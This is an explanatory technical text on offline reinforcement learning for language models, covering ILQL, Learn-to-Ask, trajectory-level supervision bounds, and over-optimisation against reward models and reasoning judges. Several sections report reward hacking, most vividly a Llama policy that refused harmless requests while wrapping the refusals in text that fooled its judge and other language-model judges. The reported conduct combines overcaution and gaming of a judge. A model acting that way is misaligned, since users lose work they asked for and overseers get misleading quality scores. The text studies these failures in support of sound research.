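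- At τ = 0.99, *V* is 0.85, close to the best logged result.

No value of τ pushes *V* above 0.9, so the inflation in the three-turn table can't start here. But if the 10% that scored 0.9 were just lucky, a high τ could make ILQL treat their luck as skill. ILQL can average out luck only by generalising across similar conversations, since the log rarely contains the same exchange twice.

ILQL works one token at a time. It first trains a model to imitate the log, then adjusts that model's token probabilities as it writes:

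π(*a* | *s*) ∝ π0(*a* | *s*) exp(*k*(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)))

where *a* is now a token, π0 is the imitating model and *k* sets the strength of the adjustment. This has the same form as the exponential target, with *Q* − *V* in place of the reward. Suppose the imitating model would begin its reply with "Congratulations" 75% of the time and "How" (as in "How much have you saved?") 25% of the time. If *Q* − *V* is −0.1 for the first word and 0.3 for the second, then at *k* = 4 the probability of "How" rises to 62%.

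The imitating model still assigns a little probability to tokens that never appear at that point in the log. Snell and colleagues therefore added a small loss that lowers the values of other tokens relative to the logged one.

Their main conversational test used GPT-2 small, an early language model. It asked questions about a hidden image, and a second model answered them. The reward was −1 for each turn after which the image could not be accurately predicted from the conversation. Two variants also penalised questions that led to "yes" or "no", or more broadly to uninformative answers. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better:

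| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Broader penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Imitating the best conversations | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Single-step values | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

ILQL had no advantage on the standard reward, probably because the people in the log already asked questions that scored well on it. It helped when the desired behaviour differed from what was common in the log. Single-step values, which are simpler to train, also gave most of the gain over imitation.

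Snell and colleagues also tried training a policy with exponential weights instead of adjusting probabilities as it wrote replies. The policy scored −5.96 with the yes/no penalty, not far below ILQL, but its results varied about six times as much between training settings. A version of the MIT algorithm scored −10.05. However, ILQL took about twice as long to train as supervised methods and needs two networks to write each reply.

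The image task has a correct answer, and a simulated partner supplied the responses. For a more subjective reward, Snell and colleagues used real upvotes to train models to write Reddit comments. ILQL's comments scored 9.83 out of 10, compared with 7.06 for imitation of upvoted comments. These scores came from a separate model that predicts upvotes, so Reddit users might have rated the comments differently.

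### Learn-to-Ask

Wei and colleagues at Alibaba also cite the instability of offline value estimates. Their October 2025 method, Learn-to-Ask, learns from pharmacists' conversations without a value function. It assumes that the questions an expert asks later in a conversation show what was still worth asking earlier. Each turn therefore gets its own reward, and the conversation's outcome doesn't have to be divided among the turns. The method requires that a logged conversation reached its goal but uses no other information about the outcome, such as whether the medicine helped.

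The instructions to the model that reads the log include an example in which a customer has a cold and a bad cough. The pharmacist asks about fever (there is none), then learns that the cough brings up yellow phlegm. Before the fever question, the list of facts still to obtain contains fever, type of cough and colour of phlegm. After the customer answers it, the last two remain. The correct decision is to stop when the list is empty or the conversation has ended.

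The reward for each turn is

*R* = *R*ₛ × (1 + *w* × *R*ₐ) + *F*

where *R*ₛ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop is correct and 0 otherwise, and *R*ₐ is the grader's score for the question (1, 0.5 or 0). The weight *w* sets the importance of good questions. When the model continues correctly, *F* is 1 for a message with exactly one question and 0.5 for one with two. This discourages it from listing many questions in the hope that one matches. *F* is also 1 for a correct stop in the required format.

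With *w* = 2, a model choosing its next message after the answer about fever might earn these rewards:

| Message | *R*ₛ | *R*ₐ | *F* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the cough brings up phlegm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Asks how long the cough has lasted | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Asks about a favourite food | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stops | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two rewards is meant to avoid rewarding the model for a good question asked at the wrong time. Adding them instead made little difference, which is unsurprising because once the list is empty, there is nothing left for a question to match.

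More usefully, the list ignores order. One pharmacist may ask about fever first, and another may start with coughing. Plain imitation would teach the model to follow the more common order, and preference pairs built from both conversations would conflict. Learn-to-Ask rewards either question while both facts are missing.

Wei and colleagues kept 400 of their 2,000 conversations for testing. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a general language model:

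| Training | Precisely targeted questions | Average question score | Correct stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Imitation | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Learn-to-Ask | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The two question columns include only turns where the model correctly continued. A 32-billion-parameter version improved from 0.13 to 0.37 on targeted questions and from 0.52 to 0.88 on stopping. CISPO, another online algorithm, raised the results on targeted questions to 0.47 and 0.49 for the two models, so the choice of algorithm also mattered.

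The comparison with imitation and DPO is weaker than it looks in the table. A pharmacist's own next question will usually obtain something on the list, so a model that imitated the pharmacists well should score highly. The imitation model scored only 0.08, which suggests that its training did not work properly. Wei and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, and it was lower than is usual for imitation training. The imitation and DPO models also received shorter instructions, which didn't ask for a single clear question or warn against repetition.

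DPO was also at a disadvantage because the rejected reply in each pair was deliberately irrelevant. A model can learn from such pairs to prefer relevant questions to irrelevant ones, but the pairs don't show how an excellent question differs from an ordinary one. A fairer test would have paired a pharmacist's question with a plausible but less useful one.

### How much the Learn-to-Ask results show

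Learn-to-Ask still uses Qwen2.5-32B as a judge to score the policy's new questions. If the judge rates a vague question as precise, the policy can learn to ask vague questions.

The main test measure is constructed in the same way as the reward. A score of 0.41 means that, by the grader's standard, 41% of the questions aimed precisely at a fact the pharmacist later obtained. Because the test conversations were new, the improvement isn't just memorisation. But we can't tell from the score whether the model asked better questions than before or only questions that suited the grader. Evaluation from logs generally has this problem when no reliable judge exists.

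Learn-to-Ask also treats the pharmacists' choices as nearly optimal. Their conversations usually lasted three to five turns, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the model inherits this preference for brevity. If a pharmacist forgot to ask about allergies, a model that does ask gets no credit for targeting that fact, and may lose the whole reward if the pharmacist had already stopped asking questions. *Learning to be Proactive from Missed User-Signals in Multi-turn Dialogues* looks for such gaps by finding information that users volunteered. This can reveal some missed questions, but not those about facts users didn't think to mention.

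Wei and colleagues recommend leaving routine facts off the list so that the policy doesn't ask every customer about pregnancy, but this could make the problem worse. Under their published rule, the model should stop when the list is empty, which, taken literally, would train it to stop when the pharmacist had only routine safety questions left. Their appendix mentions turns with an empty list on which the model should continue, so the actual program may handle this case differently. They also suggest a future penalty for ending without a critical safety question, which would address the problem directly.

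Alibaba deployed a 32-billion-parameter model in a service that recommends over-the-counter medicines. This model differs from the one tested above because its training data were more than 100 times larger than the research dataset. In a four-week trial, Alibaba sent some users to this model and others to the previous one. Wei and colleagues report that the new model collected complete information 93% of the time and asked good questions 88% of the time. They don't give these figures for the previous model.

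They also report that 1.87 times as many conversations led to a purchase as in historical data from a separate service staffed by people. The customers, prices or time of year may have differed. More purchases also don't show that customers received the right medicine, since a service could sell more by recommending products more readily. The abstract calls the model's performance "superior to human experts", while the conclusion calls it "comparable". The published figures are good evidence that the model was usable in a real service, but not that it advised people better than pharmacists.

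### How many conversations are enough

Learn-to-Ask needs experts whose later questions can serve as a guide. Many logs have only a score for each conversation, and recent theory helps explain when that is enough. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) describes a simple procedure that finds a reward for each turn, so that each conversation's rewards add up as closely as possible to its recorded score, and then runs an ordinary offline method on those rewards.

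Suppose two-turn café conversations have these scores:

| | Ends with the market stall | Ends with the tax lecture |
|---|---|---|
| Opens with a question | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Opens with advice | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The totals show that a question adds 0.1 more to the score than advice, and the stall adds 0.6 more than the lecture. If the log contained only the conversations that scored 0.9 and 0.2, nobody could tell how much of the 0.7 difference came from each turn.

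Jia and colleagues prove that, with enough coverage, learning from each conversation's total reward increases the data needed, compared with learning from turn-by-turn rewards, by at most a factor polynomial in the conversation's length. They measure coverage by comparing how often a given situation and reply occur together under the new policy and in the log. This can be a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole conversations, because small differences at each turn multiply over a conversation, as they do in the importance weights of long answers.

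For language models, however, the situation is normally the entire conversation so far. The comparison at the last turn then includes every earlier turn, so the advantage disappears unless the model can treat many different histories as equivalent, for example because all that matters is which facts the customer has given.

Ren and Xie (2026) calculate more exactly how much data is needed in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*. Here *H* is the number of turns, each with a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy's total reward. With constant coverage, one label per conversation requires on the order of *H*⁴/ε² conversations, ignoring logarithmic factors. When every turn is labeled, the known lower bound is on the order of *H*³/ε² conversations.

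Doubling the length of the conversations therefore multiplies the number of conversations required by 16 when each has one label, and multiplies the lower bound for turn-by-turn labels by 8. Part of this growth occurs because longer conversations have larger possible totals. If the acceptable shortfall is instead a fixed fraction of the maximum total, the factors are 4 and 2. The formulas omit the constants needed to calculate an actual number of conversations.

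Ren and Xie's algorithm learns a hidden reward for each turn from each conversation's total reward. It also learns values consistent with the Bellman equation, favouring low estimates for the current policy, and then shifts that policy towards higher-valued replies. Ren and Xie prove that compressing many rewards into one label per conversation makes learning unavoidably harder, even when the model has only two possible replies at each turn and each reply always leads to the same next situation. A similar result holds when people only say which of two conversations they prefer, with additional constants that depend on how their preferences relate to the totals.

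Both results assume that the totals are correct on average, so they allow random noise but not consistent bias. If people give high scores to conversations that flatter them, the recovered rewards will be high for the flattering turns, and collecting more conversations won't correct this.

A conversation's score must also be the sum of the rewards for its turns. Some conversations don't fit this because they succeed only if every turn does, as when a single missed drug interaction makes the final advice dangerous. Ren and Xie prove that the number of conversations needed to learn from one label per conversation can then grow exponentially with the number of turns. Suppose one of two replies is right at each of 20 turns and the logging policy chooses at random. About one conversation in a million succeeds, and a failure gives almost no information about which turn went wrong. Their bound implies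 that at least 262,144 conversations are needed to guarantee an expected success rate within one-eighth of the best policy's.

This is a worst case. A logging policy that chose correctly 95% of the time at each turn would complete 36% of 20-turn conversations without a mistake, so its log would contain plenty of successes to learn from. If the logging policy rarely succeeds, recording which turn failed would avoid having to work it out later, but someone would have to be able to recognise the mistake.

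## How training exploits a judge's errors

A policy trained against a judge learns to give answers that the judge scores highly, either because they are good or because the judge is mistaken. Early in training, the real improvements usually outweigh the effect of the mistakes. Later, the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

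### How it differs from overfitting and deception

A model overfits when it does well on its training examples but worse on new examples from the same source. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe this as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the measure is the score on a finite set of examples. Developers detect overfitting by testing the model on examples held back from training. Held-back prompts don't reveal over-optimisation, because a policy that has learned to flatter users will flatter them on new prompts too, and the judge will still give its answers high scores. To detect over-optimisation, developers have to compare the judge's scores with a better standard.

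If the policy happens to produce a bad answer and the judge scores it highly, the update makes that answer more likely, exactly as it would for a good one. This over-optimisation doesn't require the policy to represent what the judge believes or to create a false belief for some purpose, as deliberate deception would. The resulting text may still mislead people, and the text alone doesn't show whether anything like an intention produced it. Gao and colleagues treat active manipulation of the judge as a separate problem, and did not expect it from the models they had in 2022.

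### Why a wider search finds more mistakes

Suppose a judge scores café replies A, B and C correctly but gives D, the digression on the history of coffee, 0.95 instead of 0.1. If D appears only once in a log of a thousand entries, this judge would score the other 999 correctly.

The simplest way to use the judge is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws *n* replies from the logging policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy doesn't change, so any effect comes from the selection alone.

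| Replies sampled | Chance that D wins | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.86 | 0.32 |

Ten samples nearly always include B, the best reply, and rarely include D. Drawing more than ten therefore mostly raises the chance of including D.

Training towards the exponential target has the same effect when β, the weight of the KL penalty, is small:

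| β | Share of B | Share of D | Average judge score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.1% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.6% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 3% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 65% | 32% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 93% | 0.93 | 0.14 |

At β = 0.05, D's weight is 0.001 × exp(19), or about 178,000, compared with about 361,000 for B. Average true quality is 0.50, below the log's average of 0.55. With a correct judge, it would have been 0.69 at the same β. True quality is highest near β = 0.09, but a developer with only the judge's scores would see steady improvement down the whole table.

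Random error alone doesn't produce this fall. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality of an answer with score *s* is then

average quality + (*s* − average score) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

where Var is the variance. If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in score is real. The gain is smaller than it looks, but true quality never falls as the score rises.

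True quality falls only if, as with D, the largest errors are concentrated among the highest scores. Gao and colleagues expect this mainly on answers unlike those the judge learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Length may also have correlated with quality only because well-informed people write more, in which case a policy can add words without adding information.

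### How the fall depends on distance and data

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a better standard than the judge, and collecting enough human ratings is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. These curves fitted the results:

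best-of-n sampling: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

*R* is the gain in average gold score over the starting policy, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The coefficient *a* sets how fast quality improves at first, and *b* sets how strongly over-optimisation cuts into the improvement. Both depend on the judge and the method. (The original paper writes them α and β, but that β is not the penalty coefficient.)

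The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when *d* = 2 and falls to zero at *d* = 4. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions on up to 60,000. Larger judges had a smaller *b*, so they withstood more optimisation. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

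The gold standard in this experiment is another reward model, so the curves don't show any mistakes it shares with the judge. They also don't show the difference between what raters choose and what they want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, each answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A dataset of *M* comparisons mentions at most 2*M* answers and says nothing about the rest. The best of 2*M* draws is on average at most about σ√(2 log 2*M*) above the mean, so no method can gain more than that from the data. A limit of *K* on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at σ√(2*K*). The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

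√min(log *M*, *K*)

This suggests letting *K* grow in proportion to log *M*. A tighter limit leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a looser one lets the policy change in ways the data can't inform. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on *M* comparisons, with *M* ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each judge, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest judge, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in this score and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain. But √*M* explained only 80%, which is good evidence that each additional comparison helps less than the one before.

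The theoretical limit levels off as *K* grows and never falls, so it describes the most that data can support but not the harm from raising *K* too far. The errors in the comparisons were random, so the results don't cover consistent bias.

### Judges that reason before they score

The reward models in those experiments gave a score without written reasoning. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that reason first are harder to exploit. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI, which gave scores from 0 to 9 to answers to a wide range of requests. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce about 164,000 of those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. The reasoning judges learned to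 imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and then reinforcement learning trained them to predict its scores.

Each judge then supplied the rewards for training three small language models online with GRPO. The researchers tracked the models for up to 1,200 updates and had both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b score the models' answers to new prompts.

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge while their gold scores fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and led to a higher peak gold score, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. When policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 or 8 billion parameters, their gold scores also rose, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly.

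The judges' accuracy before training did not predict this difference. The table gives their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge | Agreement | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | Falls |
| 4B, reasoning learned without gpt-oss-120b's examples | 85.1 | Falls |
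| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rises |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rises |

The judges that the policies exploited included the one with the highest agreement, and the two 4B judges differed in agreement by less than one point. A judge's accuracy on existing answers was therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in training.

The rising gold scores looked like a success for reasoning judges. One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B with a 4B reasoning judge, also scored 89.6% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which a language model, in this case GPT-4.1, compares each answer with a baseline model's. The policy scored higher than DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%), both much stronger models, and lower than OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

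Liu and colleagues read more than 100 of this policy's outputs and found that it consistently refused harmless requests, surrounding each refusal with text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. Someone who asked for an essay did not get one. Anyone can see that such an answer fails, without fine literary judgement, so this is strong evidence that the score reflected exploitation.

The strategy also worked on judges that had played no part in training, including GPT-4.1, which is a different model from the training judge and compared pairs of answers instead of scoring them one at a time. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the pattern didn't stop the strategy from working either.

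The gold standard had therefore stopped measuring quality. Had it been the only measure, its rising scores would have counted as evidence against over-optimisation. The reasoning judges may have learned gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its reasoning, so that a strategy that fooled them also fooled gpt-oss-120b. Consistent with this explanation, policies earned low gold scores when trained against judges that had learned to reason without gpt-oss-120b's examples. But the experiment didn't test the explanation directly, and the strategy's success against GPT-4.1 suggests that many language models share the weakness. The starting policy also mattered, since policies trained from two Qwen models did not reach the same benchmark scores as the one trained from Llama.

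### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO uses no separate judge for the policy to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that output quality still rises and then falls.

They trained Pythia models (a family of openly available language models) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods. All three raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, but they differ in how far they push:

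- DPO always favours a wider gap.
- IPO aims for a gap of fixed size and corrects the policy if it overshoots.
- SLiC stops once the gap reaches a fixed size.

For each method and model size, they tried seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

As the policy moved further from the reference, its win rate against the dataset's summaries rose and then fell. With weaker penalties, most runs did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same examples can't explain the early decline. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

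The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than evidence for a particular formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to DPO's loss, which compares the probabilities of the two answers in a pair and doesn't directly constrain any other answer. If a café log contains only two comparisons, in which one person preferred B to C and another preferred C to B, the loss is lowest when B is about three times as likely as C, as it is under the reference policy. A policy that gives B 0.3% of the time, C 0.099% and D the rest has the same ratio, and therefore the same loss, as the reference policy, but its average true quality is about 0.10.

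The problem can also arise without conflicting preferences, although they make it easy to see. In a small artificial task, the researchers trained a network on a single preference between two sequences. All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

When DPO makes an unfamiliar answer more likely, it does so as a side effect of changing the probabilities of the logged answers. Nobody scores the unfamiliar answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy produces the unfamiliar answer and the judge overrates it.

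A developer could stop training when output quality peaks, but the training statistics don't show when that happens. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the win rate and how accurately the policy's probabilities ranked the answers in each pair. The loss was also a poor guide. A falling probability for the preferred answers wasn't a reliable warning either, because performance improved at first as those probabilities fell. They found the peak by using GPT-4, a reasonable judge of short summaries, to evaluate the outputs. Finding the peak for fiction or medical advice also requires a reliable judge, and offline training was attractive because developers lacked one.

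The data law of Aouad and colleagues doesn't show whether a larger log would delay the peak for DPO, because their experiments used a reward model to select or reweight answers from a fixed pool and didn't train a policy.

### Improving the judge

These failures may be specific to particular judges, and judges can improve. Besides having experts repeatedly correct a judge on new answers, developers can train it on better examples, give it more information, or change the question it has to answer.

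In *RLLM*, Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues trained a reasoning judge on answers from the policy it would later score, labelled by a stronger model or a checker. This made the policy's answers more familiar to the judge. They used a 32-billion-parameter judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems that a simple program can't check. The policy averaged 43.4% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for a policy trained with a standard reward model. These benchmarks have correct answers, so the higher score reflects a real improvement in accuracy.

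The evidence for tasks without correct answers is weaker. On Arena-Hard's creative writing section, a policy trained with the reasoning judge had a win rate of 14.7%, compared with 8.5% for one trained with a standard reward model. A language model judges that benchmark, and the Llama policy's refusals scored far higher on it.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* found that giving weaker judges reference answers from leading models made them substantially more accurate, and that human-written references could improve stronger judges. But as the agreement table shows, a more accurate judge isn't always safer to train against.

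*Tournament Style RL*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, replaces scores with comparisons. Before training, the developer collects and ranks a small set of reference answers that range from poor to good. During training, the judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons that the new answer wins. With ten references, one mistaken comparison changes the reward by only 0.1.

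Because the references stay the same, a reward of 0.7 reflects the same judged quality throughout training. Some other methods compare the policy's answers with one another, including *ArenaRL* for travel planning and web research and *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) for long-form writing. In *Tournament-GRPO*, the opponents change along with the policy, so a developer can't tell from a flat reward curve whether the policy has stopped improving.

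Fixed references may also limit the effect of a large error. Suppose the judge still overrates D, but every reference is worse than B. Replies B and D then both win every comparison and earn a reward of 1, so training doesn't push the model from B toward D, or toward any reply better than B. If the developer adds a reference better than B, D beats it and B doesn't, so training pushes the model toward D again.

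Training can also exploit a judge that compares pairs of answers. Liu and colleagues trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge of this kind, and the policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing section and 86.2% on its hard prompts, again by producing text that manipulated the judge. To track progress, they compared the policy with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o, and the policy's win rate according to the gold judge also rose.

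*Tournament Style RL* produced better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people also preferred its outputs in blind comparisons. The human comparisons make it unlikely that the gains came only from exploiting the judge's errors. They support the method for those tasks and that amount of training, but they can't rule out a decline with longer training or a bias that the people and the judge share.

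## Whether staying close to the data protects against a bad judge

Instead of improving the judge, a developer can limit how far the policy moves from answers that someone has already assessed. The argument that offline training does this, and so contains the damage from a bad judge, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The worst exploitation uses answers unlike those anyone has assessed.
2. Offline training can keep the policy near assessed answers.
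3. The labels on those answers are roughly right.
4. Offline training therefore limits the harm.

A policy can stay close to a log and still learn from wrong labels, so the premise about labels needs to be examined separately. The other two premises are about distance from the data, and both are only partly true.

### Where the largest errors hide

A judge can be nearly perfect on a log and badly wrong about the answers a new policy gives. Let *C* measure how poorly the log covers the new policy:

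*C* = Σ π(*y*)² / π0(*y*)

where π is the new policy and π0 the logging policy. *C* is 1 if the two are identical, 3.3 for a policy that always gives reply B, and 1,000 for one that always gives D. A standard inequality then limits the judge's error:

average error under the new policy ≤ √(*C* × mean squared error on the log)

The earlier judge that scores D at 0.95 instead of 0.1 has a mean squared error of about 0.0007 on the log. By the inequality, its average error is at most 0.05 for the policy that always gives B, but can be as high as 0.85 for the policy that always gives D, which is its actual error there. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for judges trained on pairs of answers.

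Large errors can therefore go unnoticed in answers that are rare in the log, which supports the first premise. But judges also misjudge common answers. The flattering reply C makes up a tenth of the log, so a policy that always gives C because the judge overrates praise is still giving an answer that is common in the log. C's quality is 0.4, much better than D's 0.1. Staying close to the data limits the harm to that of the worst answer that is common in the log. This limit is reassuring if competent advisers wrote the logged answers, but much less so if one in ten of those answers is dangerous.

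### Pessimism

A developer can build caution about rare answers into training by ranking each answer by a *lower confidence bound*, which is its estimated value minus a penalty for uncertainty:

lower bound = average rating − *c*/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of ratings and *c* sets the degree of caution. If ratings are independent and lie between 0 and 1, setting *c* to 1.22 ensures that the true average rating of any one reply is above its bound at least 95% of the time. Suppose D appears once in a café log of a thousand entries, and that one person happened to rate it 0.95:

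| Reply | Ratings | Average rating | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| B | 300 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| C | 99 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| D | 1 | 0.95 | 1.22 | −0.27 |

A method that trusts the averages chooses D, while a pessimistic one chooses B. D would need 15 ratings averaging 0.95 to overtake B.

The bound applies to the average rating people would give, so it offers no protection if they consistently overrate something. It also relies on counting identical answers, which are rare in real text logs. Methods for language models therefore need a substitute for the count, such as disagreement between several models or the answer's probability under the reference policy.

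### Good policies from wrong rewards

In some control tasks, pessimism can produce a good policy even when the reward is completely wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in existing logs with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies, using five offline algorithms on simulated walking and running tasks from the D4RL benchmark and robot-arm tasks from Meta-World.

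In D4RL's hopper task, a one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies trained on wrong rewards with ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, often did better than both the policy that had collected the data and plain imitation. In a few cases they beat policies trained on the true reward.

This happened because the recording stopped whenever the robot fell, so longer recordings came from better hopping. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low value to situations the log doesn't cover, including anything after a fall. The policy therefore learns to avoid falling, and a robot that stays up the way it did in the log is usually moving forward too. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct".

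The results depended heavily on the data:

| Data | Results with wrong rewards |
|---|---|
| Hopper and walker2d (a two-legged robot), where longer recordings had higher scores | ATAC and PSPI, another pessimistic algorithm, generally did well. IQL sometimes did, and CQL failed on nearly all the walker2d data. |
| Recordings of near-optimal policies | All five algorithms reached expert level on walker2d and halfcheetah. IQL and CQL did worse on hopper. |
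| Hopper and walker2d "medium-replay", a mixture of many policies | Policies generally did worse than with the true reward. |
| Other halfcheetah data, where every recording lasted 1,000 steps | Most policies did no better than imitation. |

The fifth algorithm, Decision Transformer, was mostly insensitive to the reward, perhaps because it doesn't explicitly maximise reward. On the robot-arm tasks, ATAC and PSPI generally matched or beat imitation, and most of the exceptions were tasks where they also did poorly with the true reward.

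Before training on wrong rewards for hopper and walker2d, Li and colleagues removed the final step of recordings that ended in a fall. This probably helped, because with that step included, a policy trained on negated rewards might have learned to fall quickly to avoid further penalties.

Their theorem has three main conditions. The log must cover everything the best policy would do, and the algorithm must be pessimistic enough. The data must also have a "positive bias", meaning that any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward also does nearly as well as possible on the true reward. Under these conditions, the trained policy is close to optimal and rarely leaves the data. It also stays safe if the data contain only safe situations.

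The last condition is the hardest to meet with language. Nobody stops recording a conversation because the advice was bad, and a long conversation may mean that the user had to keep asking. A single answer has no later steps to survive. The pessimistic rule from the table above would choose A, the most common reply, if every rating were set to zero, and C if every rating were negated. It would still avoid D, but A's quality of 0.5 and C's of 0.4 are both below the log's average.

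Logs of skilled people's work may have some positive bias, since a policy that stays close to what good pharmacists ask can't perform very badly. But Li and colleagues note that even an expert's logs can lack this bias if they include occasional very poor choices, because a wrong reward can favour those choices. A developer could remove bad answers from the log before training, but would need a reliable judge to find them.

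Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, to find out how much of an algorithm's success comes from the reward. When Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues ran a similar test on eBay's translations, shuffling the star ratings did not change the result. A developer who trains on chat logs could run this control before crediting users' feedback for an improvement.

### Why a KL penalty can be too weak

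Training a policy on a fixed log doesn't by itself keep it near that log. DPO, for example, can favour answers outside its data, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty.

Under a KL penalty, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(*R*/β), where *R* is the range of possible rewards. With *R* = 1 and β = 0.05, that factor is 485 million. A rare answer can therefore become common, as D did in the earlier calculation when its share rose from 0.1% to 32%.

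The reference policy can add another weakness, because it usually imitates the people or models whose behaviour the developer trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that an imitator assigns some probability to behaviour it can't rule out. A careful adviser might never answer the café question with the history of coffee, but a model trained on a thousand of the adviser's replies might still give D a probability of 0.001. A policy that always gives D would then have a KL divergence of only 6.9 from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the adviser. The paper proposes a pessimistic imitator that follows the rule "Don't do anything I might never do" and asks a person for help when it is unsure. This imitator may need human oversight indefinitely, and sometimes no usable policy is close to it.

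### The chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues add a different penalty, the *chi-squared divergence*:

½ Σ (π(*y*) − π_ref(*y*))² / π_ref(*y*)

If the reference policy also produced the log, this equals (*C* − 1)/2. The penalty therefore grows with *C*, which limits how well a judge's accuracy on the log carries over to the new policy. KL divergence grows much more slowly. It rises from 1.2 for a policy that always gives B to 6.9 for one that always gives D, while *C* rises from 3.3 to 1,000.

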